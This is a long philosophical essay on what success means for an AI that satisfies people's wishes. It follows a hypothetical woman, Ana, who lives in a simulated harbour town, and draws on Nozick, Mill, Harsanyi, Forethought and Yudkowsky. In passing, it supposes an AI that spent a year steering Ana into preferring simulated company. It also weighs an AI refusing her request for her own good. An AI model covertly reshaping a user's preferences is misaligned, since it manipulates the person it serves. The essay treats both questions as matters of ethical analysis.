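This is partly true. If there are no moral facts, a moral verdict on the harbour town must depend partly on the values of the person who gives it. But it isn't a report about that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes reporting an attitude from expressing one. If her cousin's claim "It was wrong to build the town" only meant "I disapprove of building the town", Ana would have to agree with it, since she knows her cousin disapproves. She disagrees because her cousin is talking about the town. Viktor is also applying a standard that he values when he calls Ana's life a success because she prefers it.

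Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, is a convinced anti-realist but still judges possible futures. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he claims that a future populated by AIs that don't value friendship, compassion or connection for their own sake would be bad, and that we should try to avoid it. He says he can't prove this, because it is a moral claim, but he feels strongly about it.

The blogger nostalgebraist compared people like Byrnes to a soldier who admits he would wave another flag if he came from another country, then goes off to kill for his own. Byrnes accepts the comparison. If he were a sadist, he would value suffering, but he isn't, so he values its absence and will fight for it. He can't, however, argue a sadist out of sadism. He reports that when people appeal to sociopaths' better nature, the sociopaths just learn to manipulate others more effectively.

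His position shows that an anti-realist can sincerely call an outcome bad. That judgement alone doesn't settle whether to override somebody's wishes. Unlike a sadist, Ana hurts nobody, and an anti-realist who values both friendship and liberty might think her life sad but not interfere. Yudkowsky's wish in *Interpersonal Entanglement* that humankind stay together likewise doesn't settle whether to override people who want otherwise.

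In the discussion with Ord, Yudkowsky tried to give such verdicts a firmer basis. He proposed that words like "right" refer to what is fair, just, freedom-promoting, happiness-creating and so on, as we would understand these things with better knowledge and reflection. Moral claims can then be true, even though most possible minds wouldn't care about them. Another commenter objected that this makes it hard to talk about *humans* whose moral preferences differ. If Ana and her cousin would still disagree after ideal reflection, they may mean different things by "right", and the company can't use the definition to decide which of them to follow.

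The rejoinder therefore limits the cousin's authority, but her verdict still has content. The company had to choose a target for its AI, and if there are no moral facts, it could only choose based on somebody's values. She can argue that it should have used better values, as long as she admits that "better" also expresses her own.

### When nobody objects

Suppose instead that Viktor is wrong and there are moral facts. The cousin's complaint could then be true regardless of what anyone thinks. But the company would also have more to worry about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can all be mistaken about facts that don't depend on our attitudes, so an AI that gave everyone what they wanted could do something terrible without anyone complaining.

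Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, observes that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. These wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims.

The victims of a future wrong might be happy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel, suggests that people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and enjoy it. If the harbour towns had sentient partners of this kind, both the residents and the partners would be content. But if it is wrong to own a sentient being, even a cheerful one, the design would be a target failure that no survey of preferences would detect.

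*No Easy Eutopia* applies the worry to the future as a whole. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War and environmental destruction have ended, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this future could still miss most of the available value, even though someone who thinks that people should get to live the lives they want will probably feel that it is about as good as things can get. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a fifty-fifty gamble between the first and extinction is better than getting the second for certain.

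A popular future could fall short in several ways. If happy lives add value without limit, a civilisation that stays in one solar system when about 20 billion galaxies are within reach loses nearly all the value it could have created. An objective list theorist would say that people who fill the universe with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy have lost almost everything that matters. A hedonist might say that filling it with lives of friendship and achievement squanders resources that could have produced much more bliss. The inhabitants might not mind in either case, and they could also engineer their own preferences, or their children's, to be highly satisfied with something mediocre.

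The essay treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1, to show how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth. Its average score is 0.74, but its value is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. If each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

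Much of the model's conclusion is built into its setup. For example, splitting "friendship" into "having friends" and "seeing them often" will usually lower the score for the same world. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that because no factor can be negative, the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which we could easily produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill's view also implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-perfect future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. That gamble is hard to accept, and they admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious for this reason. Someone who refuses the gamble may simply have a different view of value.

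Even if they are right, a future that loses most of its possible value need not be bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value would be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might score no better. As with Stephen's Mars, whether such a future counts as a failure depends on what we compare it with.

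Longer reflection might not correct the error. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if realism is true, the correct morality would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate us, people may avoid learning something that would make them act against their interests. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate us, people may learn the truth and ignore it, as some of us believe we should give more to charity but don't. An AI that followed idealised preferences would have the same problem, unless the idealisation happened to lead people to the moral facts and make them care about them.

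Street's best-known argument, from 2006, makes such luck look unlikely. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors have descendants. If moral facts are independent of that process, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. Street concludes that we should give up realism. A realist who accepts the rest of her argument but still believes in independent moral facts has reason to be very worried about an AI that does what humans want.

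### Why a realist might defer anyway

A realist could think that Ana's life is objectively poor and that the company was still right to give it to her, because one of the moral facts may be that people are entitled to run their own lives. Forethought notes that a moral view can rank outcomes without always requiring us to bring about the best one. On such a view, Ana's life in the harbour town is a worse outcome than a happy marriage to Marek, the bookbinder she might have met, but the company would have wronged her by arranging the marriage against her will.

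This defence covers only decisions that are Ana's to make. It wouldn't entitle her to a sentient partner made to adore her, because his life isn't hers to run. It also asks the AI to defer out of respect for her autonomy, not to satisfy her preferences as such. If Ana wanted the town because the AI had spent a year steering her towards it, that respect might count against giving it to her.

The other defence is that the company doesn't know what the moral facts are, even if there are any. Suppose its staff are 70% sure that Ana would be 10 points better off if the AI refused to build the town. If they are wrong, they think refusing would leave her 30 points worse off, because she would lose a life that suits her and her say in the matter. The expected result of refusing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2 points, so they should have the AI build the town even though they think it is probably bad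 for her.

But if a mistaken refusal lost her only 10 points, refusing would come out ahead by 4. The argument therefore supports deference only where the makers' confidence is low or wrongly overruling someone would do a lot of harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view, so deferring to people's preferences also risks being wrong about what matters. But they also warn that a society too anxious about moral error could become meddling and paranoid, and lose the freedom and openness it needs in order to improve.

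Uncertainty about what is good for people is a better reason to let them try things than to let them do something irrevocable. If the company might be wrong about what is good for Ana, Ana might be wrong too, and she is more likely to find out if she can still come home. A realist who defers to people's preferences because of this uncertainty would not worry much about the harbour town but would object strongly to CelestAI's pony world, however much its inhabitants liked it.

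## What counts as success when people want different things and their choices affect others?

If philosophers proved that there are moral facts, and that one of them is that people should live the lives that are best for them, Viktor and Ana's cousin could stop arguing about whether such facts exist. They would still have to decide what the company should build, because the best life for Ana might be a miserable one for her cousin.

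*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) describes three possibilities. One kind of life might be objectively best for everybody. The best lives for different people might differ so much that no single community could suit everyone. Or a wide range of very different lives might tie for best by any objective standard. Nozick finds it incredible that one society would be best for all. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Buddha, Frank Sinatra and many others, ending with "you, and your parents", and asks the reader to imagine all of them living in any utopia that anyone has described in detail.

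If everyone wanted the same kind of life and agreed on how to divide the work, they would have no conflict to settle, even if there were no moral facts. Conflicting preferences are therefore a separate problem from anti-realism, and an AI designed to defer to preferences has to deal with them whether or not moral facts exist. It could add up everyone's preferences, act only where people agree, or let each person or group live separately as they like.

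### Adding preferences up

The usual argument for adding preferences up relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it assumes that the AI and all the people choose consistently enough for a utility function to represent what each of them prefers, and that the people share the same beliefs. It also assumes that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the AI. The AI's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

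U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where Uᵢ(x) is the utility of outcome x for person i, and wᵢ is that person's fixed weight. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should think each equally likely.

Suppose the AI consults three people about Ana's request.

| | Ana in the harbour town | Ana at home |
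|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 |
| Her cousin | 4 | 6 |
| A former colleague | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 20 |

With equal weights, Ana stays at home, although she is the only one who would have lived in the town. If her preferences count double, the town wins 29 to 27. The cousin's numbers are also somewhat arbitrary, since 8 and 12 would describe her preferences just as well as 4 and 6. Somebody has to decide how one of the cousin's points compares with one of Ana's, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility theory alone can't justify any answer.

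The result also depends on what the points measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is good overall, which include moral opinions. The cousin may miss Ana, while the colleague only disapproves of harbour towns. If the AI counts only welfare, it leaves out the colleague's points and the town wins by 14 to 13.

Developers already add up preferences when they train a chatbot on the judgements of many people. The standard method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. If most raters don't notice an insult to a minority, the chatbot may learn to repeat it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

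The sum also requires each person to rank outcomes on a single scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work on hard choices Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, argues that some goods can't be ranked this way. Ana might compare the harbour town with a marriage to Marek and find neither better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one should make it the better option. But if Marek's flat got a balcony, Ana would probably find the choice as hard as before. Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal.

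Ana may simply not know which life is better, and a balcony may be too small to resolve her doubt. That explanation is plausible if she knows little about either life, but less so if she knows both well and is still torn. If Chang is right, an AI that gives the town a 10 and the marriage a 10 treats Ana's values as more precise than they are, and adding other people's scores to the total won't correct that error.

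### Acting only where people agree

Coherent extrapolated volition avoids this arithmetic by acting only where people's better-informed wishes agree. Nobody gets outvoted, but the AI still needs a default for when people disagree, and leaving things as they are favours whoever likes them that way. If Ana wants the town and her cousin doesn't want her to have it, the AI won't build it. If the town already exists and the cousin wants it demolished, the AI will leave it standing.

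Requiring billions of people to agree unanimously would also let one eccentric block nearly anything. The makers could instead require that almost everyone agree, but that would be a vote with a high threshold. Or they could ask only the people whose business it is, and let Ana decide about her own life, but then they need some way to determine which matters are her business and which are her cousin's.

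### A world for everyone

People who want different things might not need to agree if they can live apart. Nozick develops this idea with a thought experiment in which you can create any world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can imagine a better one and leave. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. You couldn't be an absolute monarch in a stable world, because your subjects would move to a copy of it without you.

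The nearest equivalent in real life is a society of many communities, which people can join if the members accept them and leave when they like. Nozick calls this the framework for utopia. A community may be very strict with its members. For example, a small communist one may require everyone to share equally. But no community may force outsiders to join. A central authority stops communities from invading one another and protects the right to leave.

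In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving everyone their own simulated universe so that an AI doesn't have to combine different people's wishes. He assumes that the AI can learn what each person wants. The other inhabitants of a universe could be characters without experiences. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a compromise, but they should have a "divorce" option. He considers this arrangement strictly better for everyone except people who want others' values to be less satisfied.

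That exception is too narrow. Ana's cousin wishes her well, but she wants to have supper with Ana, who can't be in two universes at once. The cousin's universe could include a convincing simulation of Ana that has no feelings, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for people to forget they are in a simulation. The cousin would then be like Tomas, who believes his simulated wife loves him.

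Some evidence suggests that people like the general idea of living as they choose. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports surveying several hundred people about various utopias. The most popular description let people do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else's life, though every description averaged below 4 out of 5. He thinks detailed utopias put people off partly because any one way of life appeals to only a small share of them. But the most popular description also promised that everyone would be wealthy and have strong friendships, which may explain much of its appeal. The promise of strong friendships also avoids the possibility that people who are free to leave their friends will do so.

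In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Bader explains that the framework can in principle satisfy everyone at once if people care only about what sort of community they belong to. It may not be able to if some of them also care how people elsewhere live. Bader's solution is to leave such wishes out. But what a community is like depends on who lives there, and the framework lets anyone leave, so people's choices can still affect others in their community.

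### Ten or six

In Nozick's imaginary worlds, one community affects another "only by drawing away some of its members", but losing members can do a community a great deal of damage.

Suppose a hundred people live in a town, where life is worth, to each of them, 10 times the fraction of residents who stay. If everyone stays, each person gets 10. A private fantasy world is worth 6 however many others leave, so nobody has a reason to leave while everyone else stays. Then a company offers 45 people a free month in a deluxe fantasy world worth 11, and they accept. The 55 who stay in town now get only 5.5 each. After the month, the deluxe features disappear and the fantasy is worth 6 again, but anyone who returned to town alone would get only 5.6. So the 45 stay in their fantasy worlds, the other 55 leave town too, and everyone ends up with 6.

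Each of the hundred people did what they preferred at each step, given what the others were doing, but all of them would rather have the full town back. An AI that judged each choice separately would conclude that everyone got what they wanted.

Living in the town is worth as much as the fantasy, 6 per person, only if 60 people live there. With 59 residents, each has 5.9, so someone who leaves for the fantasy gains 0.1. The other 58 each lose 0.1, or 5.8 in total, but his own preferences may give him no reason to count their loss.

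Coming back is much harder than leaving, because the first person to return to the empty town would get only 0.1. In Nozick's thought experiment, the residents could imagine the full town and move there together, so a world where everyone has 6 would not be stable. Bader points out that moving is difficult in real life, so people may stay in a community they don't like best. One difficulty is getting sixty people to move on the same day. People staying in a fantasy world is therefore poor evidence that it is what they most want.

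Something similar seems to happen with social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which college students' answers had real financial consequences. By the standard measure, TikTok and Instagram made people better off, but the result was negative once the team counted the effects on non-users. According to the Hamilton Project, students who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, but they would also pay an average of $24 to have it turned off for everyone on campus, including themselves. When the researchers included the minority who didn't use TikTok, the average payment to turn it off rose to $43.

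Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026) call this a "product market trap", and find that fear of missing out is a key reason students use the platforms. The averages may hide many students who would hate to lose TikTok. The mechanism is also a little different, because nobody misses out on what happens in somebody else's private fantasy world. People would enter their own because there was less and less to stay for outside. The people in Weijers's survey likewise found a private experience machine more attractive when their family and friends had already gone.

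The hundred townspeople all want the same thing, so an AI could help them without overruling anyone. It could ask each of them privately whether they would return if enough others did, and then announce a date. Suppose instead that the fantasy is permanently worth 11 to 45 of them and 6 to the other 55. The 45 leave even though the town is full, and the other 55 follow because the town is then worth only 5.5 to them.

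| | If everyone stays | If everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The 45 who prefer the fantasy | 10 each | 11 each |
| The 55 who prefer the full town | 10 each | 6 each |
| Total | 1,000 | 825 |

An AI that adds up preferences would keep everyone in the town. One that acts only on agreement would have no agreement to act on. One that gives each person a separate domain of choice would let everyone leave, and everyone would. Nozick would not think the 45 had wronged the others, since he holds that someone who can't find enough people willing to live the way he wants has no right to other people's cooperation.

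The 55 could try to pay the 45 to stay. If each of the 55 gave up one point and the 45 shared those points equally, the 45 would have about 11.2 each and the 55 would have 9, so everyone would be better off than if they all left. This might work if people valued a full choir or a bus service. It works less well for friendship, because the 55 want neighbours who would come to supper without being paid.

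### Rules that people could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing aggregation with norms that people with different values could accept. People would negotiate standards for each kind of AI based on its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should serve its user without harming anyone else. Ideally, the makers could justify these standards to everyone affected "on grounds that none can reasonably reject". Agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome, and largely self-interested people have a reason to accept rules that benefit them all.

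In the original town, this approach works well if people judge rules rather than single departures. When one of the last 59 people leaves, he gains 0.1 and each of the others loses 0.1, so none of them has a larger complaint than he would have if they stopped him. But a rule that lets companies empty the town with free offers leaves everyone 4 points worse off, so all hundred residents could reject it in favour of one that limits how many people a company may recruit at once.

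The town where 45 people really do prefer the fantasy is a harder case. Each of the 45 would lose 1 point if kept there, and each of the other 55 would lose 4 if the 45 left. The two groups might compromise, perhaps with the 45 spending weekends in the town. But the terms depend on what happens if the talks fail. If people are free to leave, the 55 have to offer the 45 something to stay, but if leaving requires permission, the 45 have to offer something to get it. To negotiate fairly, the residents need some idea of what each is entitled to at the start, which is much of what they disagree about.

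Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have an answer for many disagreements. If an AI has little effect on others, each party can use its own AI and lose only the benefits of cooperating. If an AI harms others considerably, they hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. A neighbour's departure is an awkward case because it can do a lot of harm in total even if nobody attacks, robs or deceives anyone.

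### Fewer partners and fewer births

Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women all want a partner of the opposite sex, but thirty of the men choose simulated women. Even if everyone else pairs off, thirty women have no partner. Some of them may settle for simulated men, although they would have preferred real men, and an AI that learned from their choices could easily miss that preference. If some of the thirty men later tire of their simulations, the women may no longer be available. The sexes could drift apart in this way, as Yudkowsky feared, even if few people wanted them to.

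These women have lost something, but no man owes them a relationship. Nozick's view that we have no right to other people's cooperation is most convincing here, since enforcing a right to somebody's love would be horrible. A company can still take the loss seriously, for example by having its AI introduce lonely users to one another. The loss is smaller if most of the thirty men would have stayed single anyway.

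Births may also fall if people have simulated partners during the years when they would otherwise have started a family. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. If simulated partners then reduced births by a fifth, to 1.2, each generation would be about 57% as large. After two generations, the population of young people would be about a third of its original size, instead of about half.

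It is hard to say whose preferences this frustrates. Would-be grandparents might be sad, and villages might lose their schools. There would be fewer workers to support the old, though an AI that can build Ana a harbour could probably do much of that work. Children who are never born have no preferences. If the AI ignores possible people, it will see nothing wrong with a generation that happily chooses to be the last. If it counts them, it may have to create as many satisfied people as it can, whatever existing people want. Carlsmith thinks possible people are one of the problems that defeat pure preference utilitarianism, the view that we should do nothing except satisfy preferences.

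Children who already exist have a much clearer claim. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) gives the example of a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion with money that should go on a child's emergency dental care. Nozick also recognises that someone who moves to another community may abandon family obligations, and says the principles for such cases will be complicated. Ana's case is simpler than many others, partly because she has no children.

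### Disapproval

Ana's former colleague disliked her move to the harbour town, though he lost nothing by it. Carlsmith calls such attitudes "meddling preferences" because they concern choices that properly belong to other people. He imagines kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to use their own resources to make paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a terrible waste, but a liberal would ask only whether the paperclip lovers are hurting anyone. Nozick agrees that merely knowing that nonconformists exist may make someone very unhappy without harming him.

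Counting disapproval would have the strange effect of giving Ana a weaker claim to her way of life than a woman with fewer disapproving acquaintances. Ana's acquaintances could weaken her claim further by getting more upset. Bader's reason for leaving such preferences out also applies, because people who disapprove of each other can't all have their way.

But ignoring preferences about how other people live isn't neutral either. Bader concedes that every framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. If someone most wants men and women to go on living together, an AI that considers only his preferences about his own household does very little for him. It would also be absurd to ignore people's wish that nobody torture children, which is a preference about how others live too. Carlsmith accepts that liberal tolerance doesn't extend to abusing a child in one's own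 living room or a digital mind on one's own computer.

The torture example is a weaker argument for counting disapproval than it first appears. A child has a claim to protection even if all the neighbours are indifferent, so the AI can reach the right answer without counting their outrage. The man who wants the sexes to stay together can't point to such a victim. Nozick would let him be a "missionary", who tries to persuade everyone to live in one way, but not an "imperialist", who forces them. Yudkowsky's wish that humankind stay together is a missionary's wish, since he doesn't claim it binds anyone else.

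Peter's sister Anna disapproves of his fantasy world and also misses him. Her disapproval is a meddling preference, but her loneliness concerns her own life, so a rule against meddling gives no reason to ignore it. An AI might struggle to count her loneliness without also counting her disapproval. Anna herself may not know how unhappy she would still be if Peter had instead left for a monastery she admired.

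### Partners who are made to please

So far we have considered only how the partners affect their users and the people those users leave behind. If Ana's partner were sentient, the AI's choice would affect him more than anyone. Suppose the company designed him to love her and enjoy life in the harbour town, and he says every evening that he is happy.

A being that seems content may not be. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company whose digital assistants are sentient and want time off, but are designed to express satisfaction at working 168 hours a week. They also imagine a companion that longs for freedom, knowledge and achievement, but behaves like a contented dog. A cheerful manner is decent evidence of a cheerful mood in a human or a dog, but much weaker evidence in a being whose makers chose its manner and had a commercial reason to make it cheerful.

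Schwitzgebel and Sebo therefore propose that AI systems should prompt emotional reactions that fit what the systems can feel and how much they matter morally. This would rule out the contented-dog disguise and count against making a partner without feelings so lifelike that users sacrifice real people for it. Schwitzgebel and Sebo allow role-play if the user's ordinary attitudes return when it ends, but Ana's has been going on for ten years.

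Suppose investigators could examine the sentient partner's mind and found that he really is delighted. A hedonist and a simple desire theorist would both say that he is doing well. The company could add that he would not exist otherwise. It also didn't override any earlier wishes of his, whereas Ana's AI overrode hers by spending a year making her prefer simulated company. He didn't choose what he would want, but human beings didn't either.

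Creating a person doesn't excuse everything done to him. Goodreads' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia Quotes* reproduces Nozick's remark that an existing person has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims. A couple who had a baby because they wanted a servant would owe the child as much as any other parents would, even if he grew up to be glad he was born.

The partner's delight raises a different problem, which Nozick met in his thought experiment. If you could imagine inhabitants who wanted above all to live in your world, they would stay even as "abject slaves", because they could not conceive of a better one. He therefore forbids anyone to imagine people in a way that they know will produce such wants. His reason is partly technical, since his argument needs people who could be tempted away. But the restriction also makes sense outside the model, because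 a choice to stay is evidence of how good a place is for people who could have wanted something else, whereas the choice of a man designed to want to stay is mainly evidence of the company's skill at design.

His contentment is therefore a good reason to reject the complaint that he suffers, but not the complaint that the company made a person for someone else's use and arranged for him not to mind. A hedonist would dismiss the second complaint, but anyone who thinks people have claims beyond their own happiness should take it seriously.

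A sentient partner would also change the case for the town. When Ana spent three weeks with her cousin, she left behind something that couldn't miss her. A man made to want nothing but her company would have spent those weeks alone, and if she left for good he would lose everything he cares about. Her freedom to leave, which has been one of the best things about the design, would put him at constant risk of that loss. The company could remove his love for her when she left, but it would then be altering him for her convenience a second time.

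People who can create others to suit themselves can also get around all three ways of dealing with disagreement. Suppose Peter's fantasy world contains fifty sentient admirers who all want him to stay. If the AI adds up preferences, the admirers can outvote Anna and all his old friends. If it looks for agreement within his world, the admirers will agree with him. If it lets anyone leave who wants to, the admirers will stay. Peter asked to be a celebrated composer and a man nobody disagrees with, which suggests Nozick was wrong to predict that nobody would choose to be a "queen bee" among inferior beings who live to appreciate him. Nozick's reason was that people get more out of living among equals.

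Bader mentions a simpler way to protect Nozick's model, which is to generate the inhabitants at random so that nobody can rig their wants. A company determined to create sentient companions could similarly give them interests of their own, without fitting them to any customer, and let them decide where to live and with whom. Ana might then meet a man she liked very much in the harbour town, but he might prefer somebody else.

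## Should an AI ever refuse or discourage a choice for the chooser's own good?

Suppose only Ana has anything to lose. Her partner feels nothing, her cousin is happy with the visits, and no town is emptying because she left. If the company still has its AI refuse to build the harbour town, the only reason left is that the town would be bad for her. Philosophers call this paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. The company would be treating Ana, who is thirty-six, as a father might treat a small child.

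### The unsafe bridge

The classic objection to paternalism is John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. People who think a man is ruining his life may argue with him or beg him to stop, but they may not compel him. Mill thought that each person usually knows and cares more about his own life than anyone else does, and that people develop their judgement by using it.

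Mill gives the example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he might get across and he knows the risk, we may only warn him. Ana has been warned, so the harm principle protects her choice. An AI that could predict her life better than she can would weaken Mill's claim that she knows best, but not his claim that she learns by choosing.

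Mill made an exception for a man who wants to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1972 essay, "Paternalism", that this exception allows for others. If a person's ability to go on choosing is what matters, we may sometimes restrict one choice to protect many later ones. Dworkin thought reasonable people would agree in advance to some restrictions, as insurance against their own weakness. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Dworkin put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and wanted them to use the least restrictive method that would work.

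Dworkin later distinguished weak paternalism, which corrects people's means when those means would defeat their ends, from strong paternalism, which overrides the ends. If Ana wanted to live in the harbour town to practise meeting people, and the AI could see that living there would make her shyer, refusing would be weak paternalism. But she wants to live there for its own sake, so only strong paternalism could justify a refusal.

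A designer can blur the distinction between means and ends by describing Ana's ends very generally. Nearly everyone wants to live well, so a critic could call the town a poor means to Ana's own end. An AI that corrects only means has to work with more specific ends, such as having someone to talk to at supper. Ana can confirm that she has such an end, and whether the town serves it is a factual question.

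### Steering without forbidding

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a milder kind of paternalism. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any or making them much more expensive. For example, an employer can enrol all its staff in a pension and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off as judged by themselves, so in principle nudges correct only how people pursue their goals. Ana's AI could nudge her by putting the harbour town on the fourth page of its suggestions, after a choir and a dating service.

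Defenders of nudging point out that something has to be on the first page. But the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that a nudge that works through inertia or inattention bypasses people's reasoning, even if they remain free to choose. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people always have settled preferences that their mistakes conceal. If Ana would pick whatever was on the first page, she may have no hidden preference for the nudge to help her satisfy.

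The late birthday reminder that helped to change Ana's preferences was also a nudge, so steering can be unacceptable even when it leaves every option open. An AI that can try a hundred page orders on one person has far more influence than an employer with a pension form. If the AI told Ana why it had put the town on page four and the nudge still worked, the influence would no longer be covert in Colburn's sense and would be much closer to advice.

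### Options that do harm

*Harmful Options* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an option can harm human beings even if they never take it, unlike ideally rational agents, who can ignore an option they know to be worse. Offering Ana the harbour town could therefore harm her even if she says no.

Yudkowsky starts from the argument in psychologist Barry Schwartz's *The Paradox of Choice* that more choice can make people less happy. When a menu grows from two desserts to fourteen, a diner who picks one passes up thirteen instead of one, and people feel losses more strongly than gains. A commenter suggested another mechanism, that a shorter list gives people who are unsure of their tastes fewer ways to go wrong. Choosing from 64 dishes takes 6 bits (log₂ 64) of information about what you like, whereas choosing which of four friends to copy takes only 2.

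Yudkowsky also imagines a computer game with a side corridor that bypasses every enemy and leads straight to the goal. He thinks the corridor would make the game less fun even for a player who wanted a challenge and never used it, because it would always be visible. One commenter had noticed something similar in *Skyrim*, which lets players lower the difficulty at any time. He enjoyed the game more on a hard setting, but every difficult battle tempted him to switch to an easier one. If Ana married Marek, the harbour town could affect her in the same way, because during every small argument she would know that a man who suited her better was available within the hour.

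The research on choice overload may not be robust. According to one commenter, the philosopher David Schmidtz thought Schwartz had shown only that more choices make people anxious and confused, not that they make people worse off overall. Another commenter linked to a 2009 post by the economist Tyler Cowen about research that found no significant effect. The corridor doesn't depend on the number of options, but the evidence for it is a thought experiment and a few players' impressions. The corridor is a reason for the AI not to advertise harbour towns to contented couples, but a weak reason to refuse someone who has already thought of the idea and asked.

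Yudkowsky's other argument concerns options that people do take. An agent far more capable than us might understand human minds well enough to foresee a bad choice. Yudkowsky calls this "second-knowing" rather than second-guessing, and asks whether it is benevolent to offer people a choice that they will certainly make wrongly. He doesn't answer with a rule. He thinks that taking away all of someone's choices clearly wouldn't help them, and he doesn't suggest that governments should always prohibit temptations.

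A commenter replied that the hard question is whom you trust to remove your choices, and whether they may do it even if you don't trust them. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents, who know far more than their children, have strong motives to care for them, and can draw on long human experience of parents making choices for children. He added that things are different among beings far beyond us.

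The gap in knowledge between a very capable AI and Ana might be as large as the gap between a parent and a child. But whether the AI cares about her good depends on whether its makers succeeded, and nobody has long experience with AIs that overrule adults. So by Yudkowsky's own criteria for parents, the AI's foresight alone is not enough to justify overruling her.

What the AI foresees also matters. If it knows that Ana will soon be miserable and wish she had never gone, she is making a mistake by her own standards. If it foresees that she will be content for life but have nobody who loves her, it still needs a theory of welfare to call her choice wrong.

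### From a warning to a refusal

A designer who worries about Ana can do several things short of refusing her. Most of them don't require an objective list of goods.

| Response | What it assumes about the good | Acceptable without an objective list? | For Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | A choice is better for her if it rests on true beliefs | Yes | The AI tells her what the partner is, and about Marek |
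| Delay | A wish that lasts is a better guide than one that passes | Yes, if the wait is short compared with what is at stake | She waits a month before moving in |
| Trial period | Experience helps her find out what suits her | Yes, unless the trial changes what she wants | She spends three weeks in the town and three at home, then decides |
| Guaranteed exit | Her later preferences count too | Yes | The company makes sure she can return to her flat |
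| Limits on irreversible changes | Her later preferences can outweigh a firm wish now | Usually, though some people want to bind themselves | The AI may remove her boredom for a month, but not for good |
| Refusal | Someone else knows better than she does | Only if it serves her own aims or her happiness | She doesn't get the town |

Informing assumes the least, but the AI still has to choose which facts to mention and how often. Telling Ana about Marek once would let her take him into account, but bringing him up every morning would be nagging.

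The value of a delay depends on how easily people could undo the choice. Suppose a hundred people ask for harbour towns, the AI makes them all wait a month, and twenty change their minds. The other eighty each lose a month of the life they wanted, or 80 months in total. If the twenty would otherwise have left after a week, the delay saves them only 20 weeks in total. But if nobody could ever leave, and each of the twenty had forty years left to live, it saves them 800 years.

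A trial can teach Ana things no description could, but it may also give her a craving, as Carlsmith's blissful machine gives its visitors. The AI could reduce this problem by asking for her decision after a few weeks at home, when the craving has had time to fade.

A guaranteed exit is worth little if leaving is miserable. Knox and colleagues describe guilt about abandoning a companion, so a company that took exit seriously would not let Ana's partner plead with her to stay. She would also need something to go back to, which one company can't guarantee if her friends have all moved into towns of their own.

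Limits on irreversible changes are harder to defend to everyone, because people value some commitments partly for being permanent. A monk, for example, may not want vows that expire. A desire theorist can say that a person's future wants count as well as their present ones, but then has to weigh the two, and a firm present wish to be bound might sometimes outweigh the future wants.

Refusing to help with a choice is milder than forbidding it. A tattooist who won't tattoo a customer's face leaves the customer free to find another tattooist, and the harm principle doesn't require anyone to build Ana a harbour. But if a single AI made nearly everything people used, its refusal would have the effect of a ban.

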